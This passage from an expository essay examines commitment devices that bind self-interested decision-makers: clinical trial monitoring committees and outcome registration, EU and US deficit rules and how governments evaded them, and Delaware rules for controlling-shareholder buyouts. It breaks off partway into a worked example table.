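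In most large trials, a data monitoring committee reviews the interim results. It has three to nine outside experts, who typically meet once or twice a year. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) notes that the committee is often the only group with access to unblinded results while a trial continues. The sponsor sets up the committee, but its members should be independent of the sponsor.

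The arrangement does not change the sponsor's financial interest, but it hides the interim results, so the sponsor cannot choose to stop the trial when they happen to look favorable. In the motorcycle experiment, some participants read the evidence before they learned which side they were on. A sponsor always knows its side, so a trial has to withhold the evidence instead. Secrecy also restrains the doctors in a trial. Pocock warned that investigators who repeatedly see interesting but inconclusive differences may change how they behave for the rest of the trial.

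A Brazilian trial of a procedure for removing clots from stroke patients used a monitoring board together with a stopping rule. According to Ciolino and colleagues, the investigators planned to analyse the results after 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the 690 patients had completed 90 days of follow-up. Stopping at the first analysis required a one-sided p-value below 0.0125, and the result was 0.004. The investigators ended enrolment on the recommendation of the monitoring board and the trial's steering committee, and the estimated benefit barely changed when they added the remaining patients already enrolled.

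Early stopping can exaggerate a benefit, because a trial is more likely to cross the stopping boundary when chance favours the drug. Pocock cautioned in *When (Not) to Stop a Clinical Trial for Benefit* that later reports often moderate striking results from trials that stopped early. A strict first boundary reduces this risk but does not remove it.

Statisticians do not want the committee to follow the boundary mechanically. Ciolino and colleagues say it should generally not be binding, since the committee also has to consider side effects, data quality and evidence from elsewhere. This gives the committee broad discretion to override the boundary. That discretion is less dangerous here than it would be for the managers with the safety test, because the committee members do not profit from the drug.

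The committee makes recommendations, but the sponsor makes the final decision, although sponsors almost always accept the committee's advice. American regulations require a committee only for certain emergency research in which patients cannot give consent. The FDA strongly recommends one wherever patients risk death or serious illness, but otherwise leaves the choice to the sponsor. Under the current standard for trial protocols, *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, researchers should state whether the committee is independent of the sponsor and funder, or explain why they do not need one.

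### The trial that a merger stopped

A sponsor can also end a trial for reasons unrelated to its results. In 1996 the drug company G.D. Searle began CONVINCE, which compared its blood-pressure drug Covera (a form of verapamil) with two older treatments. The trial enrolled 16,602 patients, according to the Sun Journal, and stopped in 2000, two years early. Pharmacia had acquired Searle that April. Henry Black, who led the study, told the Los Angeles Times (2003) that the company gave "commercial reasons" and did not elaborate.

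The American College of Cardiology's *Controlled ONset Verapamil INvestigation of Cardiovascular Endpoints Trial* (2010) records that the sponsor discontinued the trial before unblinding the results, and Black said that neither the company nor the researchers knew them. The secrecy had therefore worked as intended, and Pharmacia cannot have stopped the trial because it saw Covera losing. Stopping without seeing the results does not bias them towards the drug, as stopping while the drug was ahead would, but it does make a firm conclusion less likely.

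Black believed the secrecy had also harmed the company. "Had they known the results, they would not have stopped the trial," he said in HealthDay's *A Promising Blood Pressure Trial Cut Short*. He argued that the drug was within a few events of a statistically significant advantage. But patients on verapamil had 18 per cent fewer heart attacks and 15 per cent more strokes, so the advantage depends on which outcome one counts. The trial's main publication, *Principal results of the Controlled Onset Verapamil Investigation* (2003), concluded that CONVINCE had not even shown verapamil to be equivalent to the older treatments. It added that the data, considered alongside other trials, suggested that drugs of this class were similar to them but not better.

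In an editorial in the journal *JAMA*, Bruce Psaty and Drummond Rennie accused the company of breaking a covenant with the volunteers. A stopping rule could not have prevented this, because it sets out when the evidence is strong enough to end a trial but does not oblige anybody to keep paying for one whose evidence is still weak. Damage to its reputation could not be much of a penalty afterwards either, because Pharmacia, the company that had recruited the patients, no longer existed when the results appeared in April 2003. Pfizer had just bought it, and Pfizer's spokeswoman said she did not know enough about the study to comment.

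### Did registration make the benefits disappear?

A stopping rule also depends on everyone knowing which outcome it applies to. In 1997 Congress passed a law that created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register where researchers declare their primary outcome, which is used to judge whether the treatment worked, and any secondary outcomes.

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, an American government body. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had prior registration, while all 25 published from 2000 onwards were registered before publication. The treatment significantly improved the primary outcome in 17 of the 30 earlier trials (57 per cent) and 2 of the 25 later ones (8 per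 cent).

In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit for a cardiovascular outcome that they had not declared as primary. If researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, they could have claimed success in as many as 14 of the 25, or 56 per cent, almost exactly the earlier rate.

This is suggestive, but a lot else changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the fall. They consider several rival explanations:

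- Later trials might have compared new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos. In fact, 60 per cent of the earlier trials and 64 per cent of the later ones used a placebo.
- Companies might have become less involved, removing a bias towards good results. But 23 of the 25 later trials had some company funding or free drugs.
- There may have been fewer good drugs left to test. Kaplan and Irvin doubt this, because regulators had already approved the treatments after earlier trials.
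- Ordinary heart care improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help. They accept that this could explain some of the fall.
- The institute itself took a direct part in nearly 80 per cent of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

The later trials on their list tended to measure different outcomes, but this does not account for the fall in benefits. By a rough count, 16 of the 30 earlier trials had a primary outcome such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which a drug can change without preventing any heart attacks. Only 4 of the 25 later trials did. Among trials that measured deaths, heart attacks, strokes or similar events, 7 of the 14 earlier trials found a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later trials.

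The dates are a bigger problem for the case for registration. Twelve of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 1997, so their researchers cannot have registered an outcome at the start. They may have registered before they saw the results, which would still prevent them from choosing whichever outcome looked best. But if they kept to outcomes chosen years earlier, something other than the register, such as the institute's supervision, probably held them to their plans.

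Very large trials often fail to show a benefit in any case. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 such trials (27.5 per cent) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. That is well above the 8 per cent that Kaplan and Irvin found for the period after 2000, but well below the 57 per cent they found for the period before. Fixing outcomes in advance probably removed some false benefits, but Kaplan and Irvin's 55 trials cannot show how many.

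### An entry can be too vague to bind

A researcher who registers a vague outcome, such as "improvement in heart health", commits to very little. Economists can readily study the effect of registering more detail, because researchers can enter an experiment in the field's main register without saying in detail how they will analyse it. About half attach a pre-analysis plan, which specifies the hypotheses and the tests.

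Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, gathered 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles about randomised experiments in 15 leading economics journals. Researchers had registered 83 of the experiments before completing them, 44 with a pre-analysis plan and 39 without. If researchers adjust their analyses until they reach significance, or journals prefer significant results, too many test statistics will fall just above the significance threshold and too few just below it. Registration alone made no detectable difference to this pattern. Experiments registered with a plan showed less distortion, at least around the 5 per cent threshold.

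Careful researchers may be more likely to write plans, so the plans may not explain the association. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that it might not hold if journals required plans, since researchers who wrote one only to satisfy a journal could keep it vague. They also call their study exploratory, because they cannot prove that they posted their plan before starting the analysis.

Two studies of registration in medicine had mixed results. Oostrom (2022) found that registration requirements reduced sponsorship bias in drug trials, while an unpublished study by Fang and Humphreys (2015) found no change in p-values near the significance thresholds after medical journals began to require registration.

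Some psychology journals go further and apply the committee's method to themselves, since an editor who prefers exciting findings also has an interest in the outcome. Under "registered reports", reviewers assess a study's plan, and the journal decides before the study takes place whether to publish it. According to research that Brodeur and colleagues cite, these articles report more results that go against the researchers' hypotheses.

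### Who compares the plan with the paper?

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked whether all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015 reported the outcomes they had planned. For each trial, they compared the outcomes in the article with those in a protocol from before the trial began or, if they found none, in a register entry. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard that lets researchers change their outcomes if they declare and explain the change, so the team counted only undeclared changes as errors.

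Across the 67 trials, researchers correctly reported 76 per cent of the 97 primary outcomes they had specified. They reported 55 per cent of the secondary outcomes. They added 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, without saying that these were new. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with discrepancies.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Trials with a protocol from before the start | Letters sent | Letters published |
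|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 3 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 19 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 74 of 97 | 29 | 58 | 23 |

The journals with the most public protocols also reported primary outcomes most accurately. Detailed public plans may discourage switching outcomes, as they seem to in economics. The team may also have found more discrepancies where it had to rely on register entries, which may be vaguer or more out of date than protocols. The table covers only five journals, too few to distinguish between these explanations.

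The editors' replies explain why so many discrepancies reached print. The *New England Journal of Medicine* denied that it had ever required authors to comply with CONSORT, and said that any interested reader could compare the article with the registration and the protocol. *JAMA* considered inaccurate registrations mainly a problem for the people who run the registers. Both journals said they lacked space for every planned outcome, although their articles included more than a hundred unplanned ones. Editors at *Annals* wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", apparently believing that the team objected to all changes.

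The editors' criticism of the registers had some merit, since Goldacre and colleagues themselves found three different sets of outcomes for one trial in two registers and a protocol from the same period. The editors' specific corrections were less persuasive. Editors at the *New England Journal* insisted that one article had reported a result the team called missing, but they had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment. The team knew of two errors of its own among the 756 discrepancies it had identified.

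Goldacre and colleagues did not assess why researchers had switched outcomes, or whether the switches favoured the treatment. They cite a 2015 review of earlier research in which eight studies had examined the second question. Switching favoured significant results in half the trials.

Checking each trial took between one and seven hours, and two senior journals then refused to print what the team had found. *The Lancet* printed most of the team's letters to it, but after an average of 150 days. In the reputation model, a dated public record should bring the chance of detection, q, close to 1, because anyone can see what the researchers promised. In practice, q depends on how many people will spend hours comparing that record with the published paper, and on whether an editor will publish what they find. A registered outcome therefore restrains a sponsor only if the sponsor expects somebody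 to check it. Keeping interim results from the sponsor does not depend on such checks, because a sponsor cannot time its decision to results it has not seen.

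## Deficit limits applied by the governments they bind

Governments have tried two methods of limiting their own deficits (the amount by which a year's spending exceeds its revenue). Members of the European Union (EU) judge one another's budgets and can vote to fine a country that borrows too much. The United States Congress has passed laws that cut spending automatically when the deficit is too large. In both cases, the politicians who wrote the limits can gain from exceeding them, because voters enjoy extra spending or lower taxes now and somebody else repays the debt. Blinding, which protects clinical trials, can't be used here because finance ministers know what is in the budgets they write.

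### Finance ministers as judges

Dutzler and Hable (2005), in *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact*, describe a free-rider problem among countries that share the euro, in which each government benefits from its own borrowing while all the members share the damage to the currency. EU governments adopted the Stability and Growth Pact in 1997, mainly on Germany's initiative, to address this problem. The Pact enforces limits of 3 per cent of national output on deficits and 60 per cent on public debt.

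In 2003, the procedure against a country with an excessive deficit ran as follows:

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, reports on the country's budget and recommends that the Council act. For this purpose the Council consists of the national finance ministers.
2. The Council decides by a qualified majority, which is larger than a simple one, whether the deficit is excessive.
3. If it is, the Council recommends corrections. The country has at most four months to act and normally has to end the excessive deficit the following year.
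4. If the country does too little, the Council can say so and then give it formal notice to take particular measures.
5. If the country ignores the notice, the Council can demand a deposit that earns no interest. The deposit becomes a fine if the deficit is still excessive two years later.

The process leading to sanctions was supposed to take ten months. A government with a deficit of 4 per cent of output would have had to deposit 0.3 per cent of output, made up of a fixed 0.2 per cent plus a tenth of the excess over the 3 per cent limit. But under the treaty the Council "may" give notice or impose sanctions, so it was not required to do either.

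Only euro countries vote on notices and sanctions, and the accused country cannot vote on its own case. It can still vote on other countries' cases, so if France and Germany are both accused, each votes on the other's case.

The Council found Germany's deficit excessive in January 2003 and France's in June. That autumn, the Commission concluded that France had taken no effective action and that Germany's measures were inadequate. It recommended formal notice for both, the last step before sanctions. On 25 November the recommendations failed to win the necessary majority of ministers in the Council, which then adopted "conclusions" that put both procedures on hold.

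The Commission and the ministers disagreed little about the budgets. The Commission had already agreed to give both countries until 2005, a year longer than before. It wanted France to reduce its deficit by 1 per cent of output in 2004 and Germany by 0.8 per cent, while the ministers settled for 0.8 and 0.6 per cent. Dutzler and Hable conclude that the ministers mainly wanted to avoid the step that would have brought sanctions close for the first time.

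They also think the recommendations failed because countries that had excessive deficits, or expected to soon, supported one another. The voting weights made this easy. The 12 euro countries had 70 votes, of which Germany, France and Italy had ten each. France's votes did not count in the vote on giving it notice, which left 60. Approval took two-thirds, or 40, so 21 votes could block it. Germany and Italy together had 20, so they could block it with the support of any other country, since even Luxembourg had two votes.

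A government can rationally vote for leniency even if it believes the accused country broke the rules. In a hypothetical case, disciplining France is worth 0.05 per cent of output to one of its neighbours. The neighbour thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of facing a fine of 0.3 per cent itself, and that France would return a favour. Leniency is then worth 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 per cent, more than twice as much. Repeated dealings, which support promises in the reputation model, can therefore also weaken a rule, and here they gave the finance ministers a reason to excuse a breach.

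The Council had a respectable defence. Growth had slowed sharply since it made its original recommendations, and several delegations wanted new ones, but the ministers said they could not adopt any because the Commission had not proposed them. Some ministers may have sincerely thought that further austerity in a weak economy was a mistake. Outsiders could not tell from the vote whether that was the real reason, because the governments voting had similar problems.

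### What the court could and could not order

The Commission sued and won in part. In *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004), the European Court of Justice annulled the ministers' conclusions because the rules listed the situations in which the Council could suspend a procedure, and this was not one of them. The Council also could not change its earlier recommendations unless the Commission first proposed a change. But the court refused to annul the failed vote, because a Council vote that falls short of a majority produces no decision to annul.

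The ministers could therefore stop a procedure by failing to agree, although they could not formally suspend it. Daniel Gros, who directed a Brussels research institute, told VOA that the Council still made the final decision on fines. The annulment also changed little for France and Germany. In *Commissie: Frankrijk en Duitsland op schema*, a statement after the ruling, the Commission reasoned that both countries had planned their budgets around the Council's extended deadline while it was in force, so it accepted 2005 as the deadline.

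Governments amended the pact that year to give more weight to a country's deficit after adjustment for the business cycle, and to allow the Council to extend a deadline if the economy unexpectedly worsened after a country had acted. These changes answered a fair criticism of the original limits, that a recession widens a deficit without any decision by the government. Anyone can compare a deficit with 3 per cent, but the cyclical adjustment made the finding of fact easier to dispute because it requires an estimate of how much the economy could have produced.

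### Turning the vote around

After the euro area's debt crisis began, governments changed the voting rule for fines. Since 2011, a fine the Commission proposes against a euro country takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days, a procedure called reverse qualified majority voting. The Council has since replaced its weighted votes with a count of countries and populations, but the old weights make the effect easiest to see. In this example, 60 votes remain once the accused country is excluded, and rejecting the fine takes 40 of them.

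| Votes for the fine | Votes against | Before 2011 | Since 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 15 | Imposed | Imposed |
| 38 | 22 | Not imposed | Imposed |
| 21 | 39 | Not imposed | Imposed |
| 20 | 40 | Not imposed | Rejected |

The 21 votes that could block a fine before 2011 are now enough to uphold one under the reversed rule. To block a fine, a coalition of countries with excessive deficits has to recruit many governments that have no deficit problem, and if the vote to block it fails, the fine stands.

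The first serious test came in July 2016, when the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action on their deficits. The 2011 rules obliged the Commission to recommend a fine, normally 0.2 per cent of output, but also let it reduce or cancel the fine. After both governments asked for leniency, the Commission recommended a fine of zero, and the Council let the recommendation stand.

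The reversed vote had made it harder for ministers to block the Commission's proposal, but it had no effect on what the Commission chose to propose. National governments nominate the commissioners, and the Commission needs those governments' cooperation in all its other work. McCallum's objection to central bank contracts applies here too, because governments had moved the decision to an agent that then came under the same pressure. The Council did fine Spain about €19 million in 2015, but for misreported deficit figures from the region of Valencia. By the end of 2025, no country had paid a fine for the deficit itself.

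### How often governments comply

The secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, an advisory body set up by the Commission, scores every country's budgets in its *Compliance Tracker*. The tracker uses four numerical tests, covering deficits, debt, the cyclically adjusted balance and spending growth. The tests do not account for legal exceptions, so a country can fail one without having broken the law.

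Between 1998 and 2021, countries met the limits in slightly more than half of all cases. Sweden, Denmark, Estonia, Finland and Ireland met them about two-thirds of the time or more, while Portugal, Greece, Italy and France did so a third of the time or less. Countries with debts above 90 per cent of output complied 33 per cent of the time on average, compared with 67 per cent for countries with debts below 60 per cent. This comparison is partly circular, because a country that keeps missing its deficit limit will accumulate debt.

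Governments also appear to have come to treat a small allowance for honest error as part of the limit. Since 2011, officials have treated a country as "broadly compliant" with two of the tests if it misses by no more than 0.5 per cent of output. Between 2011 and 2019, the average miss moved towards that figure.

Compliance with the deficit test usually improved in good years and worsened in bad ones. The exception was 2011 to 2013, when it improved despite a weak economy. Most members were then under the excessive deficit procedure or in a rescue programme, and lenders were demanding higher interest. These pressures are hard to separate, but higher interest is a penalty that other governments' finance ministers cannot waive.

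### A new pact and a new exception

Governments rewrote the pact again in 2024, after suspending much of it during the pandemic. Each country now follows a multi-year path for net spending agreed with the Council. The debt test is much easier for heavily indebted countries. Under the old version, a country had to remove a twentieth of its debt above 60 per cent of GDP each year, so one with a debt of 120 per cent had to cut it by 3 percentage points. The tracker's test for 2025 onwards requires a cut of 1 point for the same country. Few people thought the old pace was realistic for Italy or Greece, but the change also shows that governments can end a long record of non-compliance by amending the rule.

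The OECD's *National fiscal plans under the new European Union fiscal rules* (2025) compared the first national plans with the guidance countries had received beforehand. Across the euro area, governments planned less budgetary effort each year than the guidance called for. Growth estimates had changed in the meantime, so bargaining may not explain the whole difference. Gordo, in *The Implementation of the Revamped European Fiscal Rules*, worries that the reform gives independent fiscal institutions too small a role to make the new limits credible.

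Within a year of the reform, the Commission invited governments to use an escape clause for defence. The clause covers exceptional circumstances outside a government's control. It lets a country exceed its agreed spending path by up to 1.5 per cent of output a year until 2028, as long as the extra money goes to defence. The Council approved this for 15 countries in July 2025 and for Germany later that year. Russia's war against Ukraine was a genuine emergency, and the exception has a ceiling and an end date. But the governments wanted to spend the money anyway, and the Council that approved their requests was made up of their own ministers.

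The European Fiscal Board found that the Commission had relaxed its surveillance during the transition in 2024, according to Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises surveillance vacuum in transition phase*. In March 2026 the Board complained that the Commission had reviewed that year's budgets too mechanically, according to Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board warns against "mechanical" application of Stability and Growth Pact*. A mechanical review leaves less room for favours but can miss good reasons for a deviation.

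### Automatic cuts in Washington

American legislators tried to remove the vote altogether. In 1985 Congress passed the Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act, which set deficit targets that fell to zero by 1991. Each August, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) forecast the coming year's deficit. If the forecast exceeded the target by more than a set margin, $10 billion in most years, the president had to order across-the-board cuts, known as a sequester, split equally between defence and other programmes. Congress could suspend the procedure in a war or a recession.

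The cuts were meant to be so unpleasant that nobody would let them happen. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011), Senator Phil Gramm later testified that the aim had been to force a compromise, never to trigger the cuts. Congress nevertheless exempted Social Security pensions, Medicaid, food stamps and several other programmes. The exemptions protected vulnerable people, but they also gave those programmes' supporters less to fear if Congress failed to compromise.

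The law originally gave the finding of fact to the Comptroller General, who runs Congress's auditing office. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck this down because an official of the legislative branch cannot compel the president to act. The ruling concerned the separation of powers, not bias, but it led Congress in 1987 to move the finding from an auditor to the director of OMB, who belongs to the administration that proposes the budget. Congress limited the director's discretion by requiring him to use CBO's technical assumptions and explain any differences.

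The 1987 law also moved the date for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993. Since one Congress cannot bind the next, an ordinary vote was enough. Final deficits from the CBO's *Budget and Economic Outlook* (2010) show how far the government was from either set of targets, in billions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985 | Target set in 1987 | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 171.9 | – | 221.2 |
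| 1987 | 144 | – | 149.7 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155.2 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 152.6 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221.0 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269.2 |
| 1992 | – | 28 | 290.3 |
| 1993 | – | 0 | 255.1 |

The deficit came within $10 billion of the target then in force only in 1987. In 1989 it exceeded the target by almost $17 billion without triggering any cuts, because the cuts depended on a forecast and the law did not require a later check against the actual deficit.

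### Moving the money past the date

Testing a forecast of the deficit left obvious ways to evade the limit. The fiscal year begins on 1 October, and the final test came in the middle of that month. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers Become Masters of Illusion When It Comes to Gramm-Rudman Law* (1989) explained that Congress and the president could then spend as much as they liked for the rest of the year without triggering cuts.

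In 1989 the Pentagon moved a payday from 1 October to 29 September, and the government brought forward payments to farmers. These changes took $4 billion off the 1990 deficit and added it to the 1989 deficit, which no longer counted. Congress also had to rescue failed savings and loan associations, a kind of mortgage lender. It allowed up to $20 billion of the rescue money to go out before the end of September. It routed another $30 billion through a new off-budget agency, whose borrowing counted as income for the Treasury. On paper, that part of the rescue reduced the 1990 deficit by about $13 billion.

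Ernest Hollings, one of the law's three sponsors, complained that Congress was using it "as a shield to hide behind". An unenforced target can be worse than no target if meeting it on paper quiets people who would otherwise object to the borrowing. It can also waste money, for example if the government sells an asset cheaply because the sale counts towards this year's target and the lost income falls in later years.

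The cuts sometimes took effect. Keith (2004) traces each one in *Budget Sequesters*. The 1986 cut of $11.7 billion survived in full. Congress replaced the 1988 cut of $20 billion with a budget agreement after two months, and reduced the 1990 cut from $16.1 billion to about $4.6 billion. In 1991 a supplementary spending law accidentally exceeded a new limit by a tiny amount, and the resulting cut of $13 per million dollars in the affected accounts went through without trouble.

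In the autumn of 1990, the law required a much larger cut. OMB forecast a deficit of $147.3 billion against a target of $64 billion, which meant cutting the programmes the law covered by about a third. Faced with that, President George H. W. Bush and congressional leaders agreed on a five-year plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion. Gramm had wanted this kind of compromise, but the agreement also effectively abandoned his targets. Few people in Washington would have believed that the government would really cut defence spending by a third.

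### Holding Congress to what it enacts

The 1990 agreement changed what triggered the penalty. Congress set limits on annual appropriations and adopted a pay-as-you-go rule that required it to offset new tax cuts or benefits with savings elsewhere. A recession alone could no longer trigger a penalty. Congress could also less easily blame the economy, because OMB now counted the cost of the laws Congress had passed.

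The pay-as-you-go rule never triggered a spending cut. For most of the 1990s, this was partly because Congress avoided passing laws that would have violated it. The federal budget moved into surplus in 1998, and within a few years Congress was passing special legislation to prevent cuts. In December 2002, with the budget back in deficit, it set the remaining balances to zero. The rule apparently restrained Congress while both parties wanted smaller deficits, but stopped doing so once there was a surplus to spend.

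Congress passed another pay-as-you-go law in 2010. OMB records the average yearly cost of new laws on two scorecards, one covering five years and the other ten. A set of laws costing $10 billion over five years and $40 billion over ten would add $2 billion a year to the first and $4 billion to the second. If either scorecard shows a net cost for the coming year when Congress finishes its session, the president has 14 days to order cuts that cover the larger amount.

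No president has ever had to. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) adds up what Congress kept off the scorecards or removed from them between 2010 and 2025, in trillions of dollars:

| Method | Five-year scorecard | Ten-year scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Exemptions in the 2010 law for existing policies | 0.40 | 0.36 |
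| Spending or tax cuts that Congress called an emergency | 2.09 | 2.04 |
| Exemptions written into later laws | 4.70 | 7.83 |
| Balances that Congress wiped out | 4.88 | 6.85 |
| Total | 12.07 | 17.07 |

The emergency clause accounts for only about a sixth of the five-year total, and much of that came from the pandemic relief of 2020. For most of the rest, Congress wrote that a law's cost "shall not be entered" on the scorecards or that the balances "shall be zero", neither of which required it to claim an emergency.

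Congress's largest erasure of PAYGO balances came in 2025. That year's tax and spending law would have added a $529 billion charge to the five-year scorecard, enough to trigger cuts of up to $200 billion, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO*. Republicans had passed the law through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but an exemption might have counted as extraneous under that procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory PAYGO and Budget Reconciliation Legislation*. Congress therefore put the exemption in a later funding law, which needed 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, as the Washington Examiner's *Congress used government funding bill to 'erase' $3.4 trillion in deficits* reported.

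The rule gave way even though a supermajority requirement protected it. One likely reason is that the penalty would have fallen on people who had not broken the rule. Senators who had opposed the tax cuts did not want Medicare, the health programme for older people, to lose up to 4 per cent of its funding because of those cuts. The members of Congress who broke the rule would have lost nothing directly, whereas company managers who are fined pay with their own money.

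### Why the cuts of 2013 took effect

In 2011 Congress created a bipartisan committee to find at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years, with automatic cuts to follow if it failed. After the committee failed, Congress delayed the cuts by two months and reduced the first year's amount, but about $85 billion of cuts began on 1 March 2013. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Origins of the Sequester* calls them the only significant sequester since 1986.

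Cancelling these cuts would have taken a new law, as it does under pay-as-you-go. But Republicans, who controlled the House, would not accept higher taxes as a replacement, and Democrats, who controlled the Senate and the presidency, would not accept cuts to social programmes alone. Many Republicans preferred the automatic cuts to the deals on offer. Where both parties disliked the effects, they acted fast. Within two months, after furloughs of air traffic controllers had delayed flights, Congress let the aviation agency move money to end the furloughs. It also raised the spending limits several times in later years.

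The same thing almost happened in 1989. Dan Rostenkowski, the Democrat who chaired the House's tax committee, looked at the deficit bill Congress was preparing and urged his colleagues to let the cuts take effect and "make them hurt". Automatic penalties seem to last when at least one group with the power to block their repeal prefers them to any available alternative. That depends on how parties and interests line up when the penalty falls due, which the people who write the rule cannot know in advance.

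### Would deficits have been larger without the rules?

A deficit target may limit spending even if the government misses it. While the Gramm–Rudman–Hollings targets were in force, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis argued that they had constrained federal spending. It pointed out that earlier projections had shown deficits rising towards $300 billion a year. The actual deficit in 1989 was about half that.

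CBO's figures give this defence some support. The deficit fell from 5.1 per cent of potential output in 1985 to 2.9 per cent in 1989. Economic growth explains part of the fall, but the deficit adjusted for the business cycle still fell from 4.8 per cent to 3.3. But the annual Social Security surplus rose from $9 billion to $52 billion over the same years, mostly because of reforms Congress passed in 1983, before the targets existed. That increase accounts for $43 billion of the $60 billion drop in the total deficit. The targets may have contributed to the rest, along with ordinary political pressure to borrow less.

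Supporters of the 1990 rules had a stronger case at the time. Reischauer (1991), then CBO director, told a House task force that the limits on appropriations and the pay-as-you-go rule were important in controlling the deficit. Congress kept to them reasonably well for most of the decade. Yet the 2010 law has much the same trigger and kind of penalty, and Congress has ignored it from the start, so the design cannot fully explain the earlier success.

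EU members that had an independent budget watchdog before 2011 passed the Fiscal Board's tests about 20 percentage points more often than those that set one up later. The watchdogs may not have caused the difference, because a country that dislikes debt is more likely both to create a watchdog and to balance its budget. *Do Fiscal Rules Constrain Fiscal Policy?* (Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter, 2018) reviewed 30 studies and found that rules generally went with smaller deficits, though the link was weaker in studies that tried to correct for this problem.

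Italy provides a cleaner test. In 1999 its national government limited the deficits of all municipalities, and in 2001 it exempted those with fewer than 5,000 residents. Grembi, Nannicini and Troiano (2016), in *Do Fiscal Rules Matter?*, compared towns just below that line with towns just above it, before and after the exemption. The earlier years helped them separate the effect of the exemption from that of mayors' salaries, which also change at 5,000 residents. Exempted towns moved from roughly balanced budgets to deficits of about 2 per cent of their total budget, so the limit had restrained their deficits. Unlike with the European pact and the American laws, the national government enforced this limit and the mayors had no vote on it.

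## Delaware buyouts: the controlling shareholder who gives up control of the deal

Suppose a company has 100 million shares and one investor owns 60 million of them. The investor offers to buy the other 40 million for $20 each when they are worth $25. If the deal goes through, the investor pays $800 million for shares worth $1 billion and gains $200 million at the expense of the minority (the shareholders outside its group). A merger normally needs the approval of the board and of holders of a majority of the shares. The investor chooses the board and has 60 per cent of the votes, so it can approve its own offer and force the minority to sell.

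Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its judges have written much of the law on this conflict. Cases start in the Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes without a jury, and appeals go to the Delaware Supreme Court. Since 2013, controlling shareholders have been able to avoid almost all court review of a deal's price by giving up their power to force the deal through, as long as they do so before anyone bargains over the price.

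### The promise in the M&F Worldwide buyout

In *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide Corp*, Justice Holland (2014) described the deal that established this trade. The investor Ronald Perelman's company, MacAndrews & Forbes, owned 43.4 per cent of M&F Worldwide, which made bank cheques, scanning equipment and licorice flavouring. In June 2011 MacAndrews & Forbes offered $24 a share for the remaining shares.

In its offer letter, MacAndrews & Forbes promised not to proceed unless both a committee of independent directors approved the deal and holders of a majority of the shares it did not own voted in favour. It could not waive the vote later. The letter added that a refusal would not harm its relationship with the company, since directors and investors might otherwise have feared retaliation.

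The committee hired its own lawyers and bankers, met eight times and got the price up to $25. Holders of 65.4 per cent of the minority's shares approved the deal, and some of the others sued.

Courts usually judge a controller's deal with its own company by a standard called entire fairness. The defendants have to prove that they dealt fairly and paid a fair price, and they may have to do so at a trial. M&F Worldwide's directors asked for the business judgment rule instead, under which a judge leaves a decision alone if it had any rational business purpose, as the Delaware Court of Chancery (2013) explained when it ruled in their favour. The Supreme Court agreed and set six conditions for this lenient treatment:

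1. The controller makes the deal depend on both approvals from the start.
2. The committee is independent.
3. The committee can choose its own advisers and refuse the deal for good.
4. The committee takes proper care in negotiating the price.
5. The minority has the information it needs to vote.
6. Nobody coerces the minority.

If any of these facts is still genuinely disputed after both sides have exchanged evidence, the case goes to trial under the fairness standard. A judge therefore decides the facts, unlike in the safety test, where the managers decide them.

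### Why a controller would agree to bind itself

Delaware law did not require Perelman to make either promise. Under a 1994 ruling, *Kahn v. Lynch*, approval by a committee or by the minority shareholders moved the burden of proof to the shareholders who sued, but the court still reviewed the fairness of the deal. Before 2013, getting both approvals gave a controller no further legal benefit, so controllers used committees and avoided minority votes, which might go against them.

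An example with invented figures shows how the reward changes the 60 per cent shareholder's choice. In it, a committee alone raises the price to $22, a committee backed by a vote raises it to $23, and the minority approves nine times out of ten. A fairness review costs the controller $20 million and brings a 40 per cent chance of having to pay the minority the full difference between the deal price and $25.

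| Arrangement | Controller's gain from the price | Expected award to the minority | Legal costs | Chance that the deal goes ahead | Controller's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
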